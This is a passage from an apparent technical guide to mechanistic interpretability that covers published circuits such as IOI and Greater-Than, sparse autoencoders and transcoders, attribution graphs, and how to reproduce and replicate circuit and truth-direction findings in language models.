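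| Interventions that the user wants to write as a configuration | pyvene | the output against the unwrapped model |

nnterp is a poor fit for work on single heads. Its standard names cover whole layers, attention blocks and MLPs, and Dumas lists access to queries, keys and values as future work. A user can still drop down to nnsight for these, at the cost of writing separate code for each architecture. Projects that use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a few active features, need another package as well, such as SAELens, because TransformerLens removed its own support for them in version 2.0.

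## Finding published circuits, task data and feature dictionaries to start from

Researchers publish circuits in papers, appendices and code repositories, usually each in its own format. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* is the quickest source for lists of heads, because its appendix gives every head and its published role for six circuits. For task data, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the prompts and scores for six tasks in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* and share their code in the Automatic-Circuit-Discovery repository.

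Lists of edges are harder to find. The Python library auto_circuit includes one for the Greater-Than task, documented in its *Greaterthan official*. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives edge counts for three published circuits.

| Task | Model | Size | Component list | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI: the name that occurs once | GPT-2 small | 26 heads, or 963 edges | Wang and colleagues | Easy-Transformer repository |
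| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* | IOI templates, once every name is checked to be one token |
| Greater-Than: an end year after the start year | GPT-2 small | 7 or 8 heads and 4 MLPs, or 235 edges | *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* for heads, auto_circuit for edges | gpt2-greater-than repository |
| Docstring: the next parameter name in Python documentation | a four-layer model without MLPs | 24 edges | appendices of Conmy and colleagues | Automatic-Circuit-Discovery repository |
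| Acronym: "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* | template in the same appendix |
| Colored Objects: the colour of an object listed earlier | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* | template in the same appendix |
| Entity Tracking: what a given box contains | Llama 7B | 61 heads | *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* | template in the same appendix |

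Other sources may give different sizes for the same circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* counts 18 heads for IOI because it leaves out the eight backup name movers. It counts 64 for Entity Tracking, but only 61 are distinct, because head 11.23 appears in three of the four groups and head 12.23 in two. One of its captions places the Colored Objects circuit in GPT-2 XL, while the summary table lists GPT-2 medium. The head numbers fit GPT-2 medium, which has 16 heads per layer, since none is above 15.

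Most of these models are small. Miller and colleagues also examined a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, which recalls the sport an athlete plays.

The Docstring circuit needs the most caution. Geng and colleagues found that it gave the same answer as the full model on only 34% of new prompts, compared with 99% for the IOI circuit. In the original analysis, which ablated whole heads, the circuit was right on 58% of prompts and the full model on 56%. Miller and colleagues got a very different result when they ablated edges.

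### Greater-Than, a circuit built around MLPs

The IOI circuit consists of attention heads, with the MLPs left active. The Greater-Than circuit relies mainly on four MLPs. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two digits above 32 make a sensible ending.

The prompts combine 120 nouns, such as "war" and "dynasty", with start years from the 1100s to the 1700s. GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but encodes common years such as 1700 as one token. Hanna and colleagues left out the single-token years because the model would not normally produce them as two tokens.

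Since there are many right and wrong answers, they scored the model by the difference in total probability:

probability difference = Σ p(y) for y > YY − Σ p(y) for y ≤ YY

Here YY is the two-digit start year and *y* is a possible end year. If the valid years get 85% of the probability and the invalid ones get 5%, the score is 80%. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered "99" would also score well, so the task has a second measure, cutoff sharpness, defined as p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1). GPT-2 small averaged 6.0% on this measure.

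Hanna and colleagues made the corrupted prompts by changing the start year's last two digits to 01. A component that receives "1701" favours every year from 02 onwards, including many too early for a war that began in 1732.

They then used path patching to work backwards from the logits. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the logits. Attention heads have to bring the start year to these MLPs at the end of the sentence. MLP 9 relied on head 9.1, and MLP 8 relied on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

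The researchers found out what each part contributes by multiplying its output by the unembedding, a technique called the logit lens. The heads raise the score of the start year, here 32. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years above it, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the next 50. MLP 8 affects the output mainly through the later MLPs. Performance fell by 14% when the researchers corrupted its direct route to the logits, and by 39% when they corrupted its routes through other MLPs.

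The ten most important of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 together compute a rough version of greater-than, but no single neuron makes the comparison alone. Each neuron promotes some years and suppresses others in a fixed pattern. Its activation changes only the strength of that pattern, while the comparison needs a cut-off that moves with the start year.

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues fed normal prompts through its paths and the 01 prompts through the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's score. When they swapped the two sets of prompts, the difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave invalid years more probability than valid ones.

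How the MLPs make the comparison is still unclear. Their inputs are ordered by year, like a number line the model could use, but removing the dimensions that carry this order barely changed performance. The score was 64.7% even after the researchers erased all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output.

### What published circuits leave out

Published versions of the Greater-Than circuit differ. Hanna and colleagues name seven heads in their main text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) each list eight. The extra one is head 6.1, which Hanna and colleagues mention only as an addition needed for a different task. Some of their figure captions refer to heads 7.11 and 8.10, where the text has 7.10 and 8.11.

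The versions also differ in their MLPs. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* keeps all 12 MLPs running alongside the published heads, and notes that this is a different circuit from the original. This gives a probability difference of 0.768 instead of 0.727.

You can't tell from a list of heads which connections between them belong to the circuit. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues extend their circuit back to the input through MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. When they tested this version, they gave the later heads' queries normal input from every earlier component. Representing all of those inputs takes a great many edges, so auto_circuit includes only the ones from MLPs, and its edge list isn't quite the circuit that Hanna and colleagues tested.

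Converting components to edges can also greatly change a circuit's size. Geng and colleagues tried this with artificial models whose circuits are known. For one task, the listed graph had 30 edges, but they needed 587 to reproduce what the original components computed.

**Token positions.** Wang and colleagues give a token position for each head in the IOI circuit, but the Greater-Than edges in auto_circuit have no positions. If a user asks for them, the function includes each edge at every position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that circuits with separate edges for each position offer a better trade-off between size and faithfulness.

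Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift token positions. For example, Conmy and colleagues illustrate Greater-Than with "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which leaves out the words "the year" that come before both dates in the original prompt. It is best to take the clean prompts, the corrupted prompts and any random seed from the original repository.

Someone has to write the prompt pairs for a new task. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) call this the practical bottleneck that has largely limited circuit discovery to the standard tasks. Their library, CircuitKIT, can build pairs from a user's own data with a template. It also includes two well-tested discovery methods that need only clean prompts.

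Older code may also need an older version of a library. The auto_circuit function takes a HookedTransformer, and CircuitKIT's developers have checked it against TransformerLens 2.18 but don't yet support version 3.

### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

Heads and MLPs are large units, and one MLP can take part in many unrelated tasks. Single neurons are smaller, but they often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find better units by writing an internal vector as a sum of a few features, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands.

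For an internal vector *x*, a standard sparse autoencoder computes:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector *f* has one number per feature, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Each column of *W_dec* is the direction in which one feature writes. The output x̂ is an attempt to rebuild *x*. Training minimises a loss with two parts, a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

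loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

A larger λ produces fewer active features and usually a worse reconstruction. The columns of *W_dec* normally have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns.

Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild the vector (3, 4) with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A third feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it alone with an activation of 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours using the third feature.

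The penalty also makes activations too small. If the third feature has activation *a*, the loss is (5 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the best activation is 4.8, so the reconstruction is slightly too short. Some newer dictionaries avoid most of this shrinkage by replacing the penalty on activation size with another method, such as keeping only the *k* largest features or setting any feature below a learned threshold to zero.

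A transcoder has nearly the same structure but a different target. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts the contrast, a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, while a transcoder imitates what an MLP does to its input. For MLP input *z*, the loss is:

loss = ‖MLP(z) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ f_i

where f = ReLU(W_enc z + b_enc) and ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec. A sparse autoencoder on the MLP's output would show which features are present there, but the MLP's own calculation would still lie between them and the earlier features. A transcoder stands in for the MLP, so a researcher can follow an effect from one feature to the next.

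Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training these transcoders.

### Loading a trained dictionary

SAELens is a Python library for training dictionaries and loading ones that others have trained. This example loads a sparse autoencoder that Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 small, then applies it to the IOI sentence. It continues from the TransformerBridge code in the previous section:

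```python
from sae_lens import SAE

sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gpt2-small-res-jb", sae_id="blocks.8.hook_resid_pre")

bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
_, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(clean)
x = cache["blocks.8.hook_resid_pre"][0, 1:]

features = sae.encode(x)
rebuilt = sae.decode(features)
missing = ((x - rebuilt)**2).sum() / ((x - x.mean(0))**2).sum()
```

Compatibility mode is on because Bloom used TransformerLens's old processed weights. The slice `1:` drops the start token, whose vector is so large that it would dominate the result. A `missing` value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a value of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always returning the average vector. One sentence gives only a rough figure, so a proper check should use many prompts.

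Google DeepMind has released the largest open families of feature dictionaries, which cover its Gemma models. Gemma Scope (2024) provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of the 27B model. Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and adds transcoders.

Neuronpedia is a website for looking up features without running any code. Each page shows text that activates a feature, the output tokens the feature promotes, and usually a label written by a language model. According to the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, the project became open source in March 2025 and released 4 terabytes of data. It announced work on Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b that November, and on Gemma Scope 2 in January 2026. In June 2026 it added HeadVis, a tool for exploring more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. HeadVis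 may also help people who work with circuits of heads.

Sharing dictionaries saves a lot of training. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 entries, and Bloom's dictionaries have 24,576 features per layer. The encoder and decoder for one layer therefore contain 2 × 768 × 24,576 weights, or about 38 million. The total for 12 layers is roughly 450 million, more than three times as many weights as GPT-2 small has.

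Two groups that use the same dictionary can also check each other's claims about a feature by its number, because feature 500, for example, is the same direction for both. If each group trains its own dictionary, the numbering will differ and some features may have no counterpart in the other.

### Attribution graphs and circuit-tracer

With a transcoder for every layer, a researcher can draw a circuit made of features. The open-source library circuit-tracer computes these circuits, known as attribution graphs, for models of up to 14 billion parameters. It also includes an interface for labelling the graphs and tools for testing them by changing features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) calls circuit-tracer the reference implementation and notes that Neuronpedia displays these graphs for selected models.

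An attribution graph describes a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate output tokens. The library replaces the MLPs with transcoders and holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed at the values they had on that prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear:

A(s → t) = a_s × (d_sᵀ J e_t)

Here *a_s* is the activation of source feature *s*, *d_s* is the direction it writes, and *e_t* is the direction target feature *t* reads. The matrix *J* describes how a change travels from *s* to *t* through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. If *a_s* is 2 and the term in brackets is 0.3, then *s* contributes 0.6 to the input of *t*.

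Transcoders are imperfect, so their features don't account for every effect. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) suggests adding error nodes to represent what the transcoders miss. If most of the influence in a graph comes from error nodes, the graph explains little, even if the labels on its other nodes look clear.

Attribution graphs can be too large to hold in memory, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential features, then removes weak nodes and edges before displaying the graph. Someone still has to read what remains and group similar features, which *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* tries to automate.

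Standard attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, which limits what they can explain. For IOI, such a graph can show information about the name "Mary" moving to the end of the sentence, but not why the heads attend to Mary instead of John, so it omits the role of the S-inhibition heads. Greater-Than suits the method better because the MLPs compute the comparison. Neuronpedia's blog announced circuit tracing with attention in April 2026, so users should check which version produced a graph.

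### What comes with a borrowed dictionary

A dictionary's reconstruction error may be small on average but large on the task being studied. Researchers can add the error back in, which restores the model's exact output. But if the logit difference depends on the error, the features don't explain the behaviour.

The training text matters for a similar reason. A dictionary trained on general web pages is unlikely to learn features for Python parameter names, because they rarely affect its loss. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

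Every dictionary is also specific to one model and one place in it. Layers 8 and 9 of GPT-2 small both produce vectors with 768 entries, so software will accept a layer 8 dictionary at layer 9 without an error. The same can happen with a base model and its chat version. Some features may carry over after fine-tuning, but the user has to test whether they do.

Labels also need testing. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4 Turbo describes entry 2326 for layer 10 of GPT-2 small as responding to numbers, especially in ranges, measures and statistics. This label sounds relevant to Greater-Than, but the page gives no score for its accuracy. Labels for heads can mislead too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, a published "previous-token head", on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

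### Checks before relying on borrowed work

For a circuit:

- Run the full model on the task and compare its score with the published one. For Greater-Than, this is a probability difference of 81.7%.
- Print the tokens of several clean and corrupted prompts. Each pair should have the same length and differ only where intended.
- Compare the component list with the main text of the original paper, and write down which version you use.
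- Ablate everything outside the circuit, then ablate the circuit alone. For Greater-Than, the results should be near 72.7% and −36.6%.

For a dictionary:

- Match the exact model, layer and hook, and check whether the training used a start token or processed weights.
- Measure the reconstruction error on your own prompts.
- Replace the model's activations with the reconstructed ones and measure the task again. If the behaviour disappears, choose another dictionary.
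- Before using a feature's label, read examples of both strong and weak activation, then ablate the feature and see whether the output changes as the label predicts.
- In an attribution graph, check how much of the influence comes from error nodes.

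## Re-running a published circuit analysis

Checks on borrowed work catch loading errors and mismatched versions, but someone has to repeat the original experiments to find out whether the claims are true.

A reproduction repeats a published analysis on the same model and task, while a replication tests the claim on a new model, task or data set. Repeating the IOI experiments on GPT-2 small is a reproduction. Wang and colleagues briefly did a replication when they looked for name movers in GPT-2 medium. A failed reproduction points to an error or a missing detail in one of the two studies, but a failed replication may only mean that the finding was specific to the first model.

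Authors use the two words differently, so it helps to check which kind of study they mean. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) swap the two meanings in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, and blog posts often call both kinds of study replication.

A researcher can reproduce a result with the original code or with new code. Reusing the original code is faster, but it also reproduces any bugs in that code. Writing new code is a stronger test, though the cause of a mismatch takes longer to find.

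### A procedure for reproducing a circuit

1. **Fix the claim.** Write it as a sentence that could turn out false, with the model, prompts, components, intervention, measure and expected number. "Name movers matter for IOI" is too vague. "Replacing the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 with their averages over three-name prompts lowers GPT-2 small's logit difference by about 5%" is specific enough. Decide in advance how far from 5% would count as a failure.

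2. **Rebuild the prompts.** For IOI this includes the three-name prompts that supply the averages. Wang and colleagues averaged within each template because the same token position can hold a name in one template and a verb in another. An average over all templates would mix these up and remove grammatical information that the task doesn't test.

3. **Match the clean baseline.** Run the unmodified model and compare it with every published score. For IOI these are a logit difference of 3.56, the right name ahead on 99.3% of prompts, and an average probability of 49% for the right name. A mistake in the prompts might leave one of these almost unchanged, so agreement on all three is better evidence.

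4. **Repeat the interventions.** Run them as the original authors did before trying any variation. Record what replaces each value, at which token positions, and which other components stay fixed. Small details matter here. When Wang and colleagues tested whether heads copy names, they started from the residual stream after the first MLP, not from the raw token vector. It also helps to run the same intervention on randomly chosen heads as a control.

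5. **Compare the effects by size as well as rank.** Suppose three heads originally changed the logit difference by −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5, and the new run gives −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The ranking is identical, but the effects are a fifth as large, so the original account of how much these heads do has not held up. The opposite can happen too: two heads with nearly equal effects may swap places without anything important having changed.

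The baseline should match the published value more closely when the average covers more prompts. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation across prompts divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If the logit difference has a standard deviation of 1.5, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.15, so a baseline of 3.45 instead of 3.56 is within the expected variation. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.015, and the same gap would point to a difference in the set-up.

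### The IOI circuit in Murano

Murano is an open-source framework that runs steps from several interpretability libraries in sequence. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) tried it out in *MURANO* by reproducing parts of two published studies with new code. One was the indirect object identification (IOI) analysis of GPT-2 small.

They began with a sweep over all the attention heads. For each head, they replaced its output at the last token with its output on a corrupted prompt, and held every other head at its clean value. The MLPs were free to change, so part of a head's measured effect may pass through them, as in the original path patching. The score was the percentage change in logit difference:

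100 × (patched − clean) / clean

A fall from 3.5 to 2.8, for example, gives a score of −20%. The three name movers had the three most negative scores, and the two negative name movers had the two most positive.

| Measurement | Wang and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logit difference | 3.56 | 3.484 |
| Heads that most support the answer | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.9, 9.6, 10.0 |
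| Heads that most oppose it | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Name movers' average attention to the right name | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Name among the top five tokens in the copying test | above 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Corrupting what S-inhibition heads send to name movers' queries | lowers the logit difference | lowers it for two of three name movers |
| Ablating all three name movers | 5% drop | 1% rise |

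The 0.67 is the mean of three figures, 0.812, 0.742 and 0.460, so the name movers differ a good deal in how strongly they attend to the right name.

This is good evidence that the five heads are the right ones. It is weaker evidence about how much each head contributes, because the paper compares the heads with the original by rank and gives no effect sizes for the sweep.

Two of the original findings that Bayat Makou and colleagues list also differ from the main text of the IOI paper. They give 100% for the copying test, where Wang and colleagues wrote "above 95%". They also list "no effect" for corrupting the name movers' values through the S-inhibition heads, but Wang and colleagues wrote that they did not study those values further because the name movers seemed simply to copy their input. Anyone reproducing a result should take the target numbers from the original paper, not from a later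 summary.

The S-inhibition result is the clearest partial failure. Bayat Makou and colleagues corrupted the information that reached each name mover's queries through the S-inhibition heads. This lowered the logit difference by 28.9% of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts for head 9.9 and by 22.8% for head 10.0, but raised it by 4.9% for head 9.6.

Wang and colleagues reported this effect for the name movers as a group, so their finding could be right for the group but wrong for head 9.6. If the three new effects added up, the total would still be a drop of 46.8%, though this sum is only a rough guide because heads interact. Alternatively, later heads may have compensated for the change in 9.6. Bayat Makou and colleagues don't test either explanation.

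### Do backup heads explain the ablation result?

Mean-ablating all three name mover heads raised the logit difference from 3.484 to 3.520. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that this does not show that the heads are necessary for the answer.

Wang and colleagues found that ablating the three heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, or about 0.18. In both studies, the model does nearly as well without them, so the new result should not count as a failed reproduction. The results differ only in whether the small change is a fall or a rise, and different averages could explain that. Wang and colleagues averaged over three-name prompts, while *MURANO* does not state which prompts supplied its averages.

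These heads have strong direct effects, yet the model loses little when they are removed. The head sweep held every other head at its clean value. In the ablation, later heads could react, so the score measures the loss that remained after their reaction. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* compares a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the total change in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head adds 1.0 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.4, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.6.

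That study found self-repair in many later-layer heads on ordinary text, but a small loss usually remained. It ablated one head at a time, so its averages don't directly predict the effect of ablating three name movers together.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives direct evidence that at least one backup head in the IOI task responds to the removal of the name movers. It measured head 10.6, one of the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues listed. The head added 0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.21 after the researchers removed the name movers, while a random comparison head stayed near zero. Head 10.6 already attended to the right name in the intact model, with a weight of 0.29.

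The eight backup heads can't all have responded in this way, because heads in one layer run in parallel and can't see each other's outputs. This limits which backup heads could react to the loss of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0:

| Backup heads | Name movers whose loss they can react to |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 9.7 | none |
| 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 | 9.6 and 9.9 |
| 11.2, 11.9 | all three |

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 produce exactly the same output whether or not the name movers are ablated. Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads by their direct effect after the ablation, not by how much that effect had grown, which may be why they included two heads whose output the ablation can't change.

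Before the ablation, four of the backup heads resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Copying both names equally doesn't change the logit difference, and copying the wrong one lowers it. Some of these heads would therefore have to change what they copy before they could increase the logit difference.

McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's direct contribution before and after the ablation, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair. Other heads had no large negative effect before the ablation and started contributing only after it, which fits the idea of a backup.

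The most likely explanation for the Murano result is therefore that backup heads contributed more to the answer and negative heads opposed it less. This is an inference from other studies of the same model and task. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not measure the backup heads after the ablation.

Three runs with the name movers ablated would test it:

- **Run A:** let everything else recompute as normal.
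- **Run B:** hold all the other heads in layers 10 and 11 at their clean outputs.
- **Run C:** hold only the suspected heads at their clean outputs.

The difference A − B is the amount of repair that comes through attention heads. The suspected heads' share of it is

share = (A − C) / (A − B)

Suppose the logit differences are 3.5 in run A, 1.5 in run B and 1.9 in run C. The suspected heads then account for (3.5 − 1.9) / (3.5 − 1.5), or 80% of the repair. The final normalisation should keep its clean divisor in all three runs, since it can also compensate for an ablation. The causal evidence for repair in *Conditional Co-Ablation* comes from an experiment that froze sets of heads.

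Running this test separately for the backup heads and the negative heads would show which group matters more. The two shares may not add up to 100%, because changing one head can alter what another does.

Attention patterns can identify candidate backup heads with less computation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked heads by their attention to the correct name over 96 IOI prompts. A randomly chosen documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 96% of the time. Attention patterns only show which tokens a head attends to, so the freezing test is still needed.

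### A stricter test of the same circuit

Reproducing individual effects doesn't show that the whole explanation is right. Lan and colleagues describe an earlier re-run of IOI that a researcher posted as a comment on the forum LessWrong. It used causal scrubbing, which replaces a model's internal values with values from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well after these swaps as before.

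Suppose that, according to an explanation, an attention head passes on only the position of the repeated name. Researchers could then swap in the head's output from any other prompt with the repeated name in the same position, even if the names are different, without hurting performance. If the swap does hurt performance, the head must also pass on something that the explanation leaves out.

Under causal scrubbing, the circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, a weaker result than one would expect from its faithfulness score of 87%. The researcher was unsure how to interpret this, because causal scrubbing tests which components are in the circuit, what each one does, and how they interact, and a mistake about any of these could lower the score. The low score doesn't contradict Murano's finding that the same five heads have the strongest direct effects.

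### The truth-direction reproduction

The second study that Bayat Makou and colleagues reproduced concerns a direction in a model's activations, not a circuit. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2024) looked for directions that separate true statements from false ones in Llama 2 models, then added or subtracted such a direction to see whether this changed the model's true-or-false answers.

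The reproduction used the 13-billion-parameter model. Bayat Makou and colleagues collected residual-stream values from layer 14 at the last token of statements about cities and of their negations. They subtracted the average for false statements from the average for true ones. They then added this vector to the residual stream in layers 8 to 14, at two positions around the final full stop, while the model classified statements about Spanish–English translation as true or false.

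Their score is the share of the original gap between true and false statements that the intervention closes. Suppose the model's probability of "TRUE" minus its probability of "FALSE" averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, a gap of 1.0. If adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.48, the score is 0.88.

| Intervention | Marks and Tegmark | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
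|---|---|---|
| Add the direction to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Subtract it from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

These figures agree in size as well as direction, which makes the reproduction more convincing than a matching rank order alone would. Murano's standard steering step scales a direction to a fixed length before adding it, but this reproduction used the raw difference between the two averages. Rescaling that difference would have changed the strength of the intervention.

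The results agreed less closely for probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal values to predict whether a statement is true. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two kinds of probe, each with two sets of training data and six test sets, which gives 24 pairs of accuracy figures. The largest difference within a pair was 10.53 percentage points. A gap that large could mean 90% accuracy in one study and 79.5% in the other, or about twice as many errors.

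A close match on intervention results doesn't guarantee a close match on probe results, even with the same model and the same kind of data. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose which findings to reproduce from each paper, so their results can't show what share of either paper's findings would hold up. They also kept the prompts, data splits and intervention settings fixed, and did not systematically test how much the results depend on them.

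### Two explanations of networks trained on group operations

Two teams can also study the same task and disagree about how the network solves it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024), both peer-reviewed, gave conflicting explanations of small networks that learn group operations. Lan and colleagues open their paper with this disagreement.

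A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row gives another member of the set, and every operation has an inverse. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group. The network receives two operations, *a* and *b*, and has to output the single operation *ab* equivalent to doing *b* and then *a*.

Chughtai and colleagues explained the networks with representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(*g*) to each operation *g*, so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations:

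ρ(a) ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

In their account, the network turns the inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer *c* by

score(c) = trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)) = trace(ρ(abc⁻¹))

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When *c* is the right answer, *abc*⁻¹ is the operation that changes nothing, so the trace takes its largest value.

Rotations of a triangle by 0°, 120° and 240° are a small example. The matrix for a rotation by angle θ has trace 2cos θ, which is used as the score. If *a* and *b* are both 120°, the right answer is 240°, and undoing that rotation leaves 0°, for a score of 2. Undoing either of the other two candidates leaves 120° or 240°, for a score of −1.

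Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on rearrangements and found a different algorithm, based on cosets. A coset is a set of operations that share a property, such as moving the first object to the third place. If *b* moves the first object to the third place, and *a* moves whatever is in the third place to the second, then *ab* moves the first object to the second place. Only 24 of the 120 rearrangements do that. The network can combine several such facts to rule out every answer but one.

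The representation and coset accounts are more similar than they look. A rearrangement of five objects can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones that shows where each object goes. These matrices multiply in the same way as the rearrangements combine, so they form a representation. Each entry also shows whether the rearrangement belongs to a particular coset, such as the set of rearrangements that move the first object to the second place. A network that works with cosets can therefore produce internal values that look like evidence that it uses representations.

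Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) reconciled the two explanations in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They looked again at networks with one hidden layer and found structure that the earlier papers had missed. Their description of the weights uses both representations and cosets.

Wu and colleagues then tested their explanation by turning it into a proof that a given network has at least a certain accuracy. An explanation that captures how the weights work can be used to prove high accuracy with less computation than checking every pair of inputs, of which there are 14,400 for five objects. A poor explanation gives a weak guarantee or none. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, but their own gave one for many, though not all, of the networks they trained.

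According to Lan and colleagues, both original accounts were partly correct, but differences in method made them impossible to compare. Re-running either study alone might have confirmed its measurements without revealing this problem. When two explanations compete, a better test is to apply both to the same trained weights and score them the same way.

### Organised replication

Lan and colleagues, who propose a shared platform for continuous review, argue that researchers gain much less prestige from checking other people's work than from publishing something new. One group, Second Look Research, does this checking systematically and aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research. Zephaniah Roe, a supervisor, describes its fellowship at the University of Chicago's XLab as a programme for replicating safety papers that other work depends on.

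One of the fellowship's projects tested a finding about Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey (2025) had asked the models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. Their internal representation of the word was stronger when they were told to think about it. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* repeats the experiment on 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from 270 million to 235 billion parameters.

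The fellows built a vector for each word by taking the model's activations when it was asked about that word and subtracting the average for the other words. They measured how closely the residual stream aligned with this vector while the model copied the sentence. All 14 models showed the effect.

Lindsey compared the representations with a baseline of zero, but the fellows used the range of scores for unrelated words. This is stricter because an unrelated word can score slightly above zero by chance. For Gemma 3, they also had to subtract the average internal values, because a few very large entries otherwise made the results noisy. Copying the original method directly could have produced an unclear result for Gemma that looked like a failed replication.

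Lindsey saw a larger effect in earlier, less capable Claude models. The fellows found no clear trend with size in Qwen3 or Gemma 3, but they tested too few models per family to rule one out. Because even the smallest models showed the effect, they suspect that a simple attention mechanism causes it, rather than any awareness of internal states, but they did not trace the components responsible.

A separate replication, *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, also found the effect, though weaker than in the original. Measuring the word with sparse autoencoder features made the difference much more visible. The size of an effect can therefore depend on how a study measures it, even with the same model and prompts.

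Another experiment from Lindsey's paper has replicated less well. It inserts a concept into a model's internal values and tests whether the model can detect it. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no case that met Lindsey's strict definition of introspection across a range of layers and insertion strengths. The same post describes work by Lederman and Mahowald (2026) on other large open models, which could detect that something was unusual but could not identify the concept. The original experiment used Claude models, so the failure on Llama limits how widely the claim applies but does not show that the original result was wrong.

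## Testing whether a known circuit holds for another task or another model

A published circuit is more useful if it also describes other tasks or other models. Researchers who say a circuit transfers may be making any of three claims, each requiring different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Where researchers can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Same heads | head 15.14 copies the answer in two tasks | one model, or checkpoints from one training run |
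| Same roles | two models both have heads that copy the name they attend to | any two models or tasks |
| Same algorithm | two models both find the repeated name and turn attention away from it | any two models or tasks |

The first claim makes little sense for models trained separately. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 3.1 to do the same job in two models, even if they have the same architecture and training data.

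### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium

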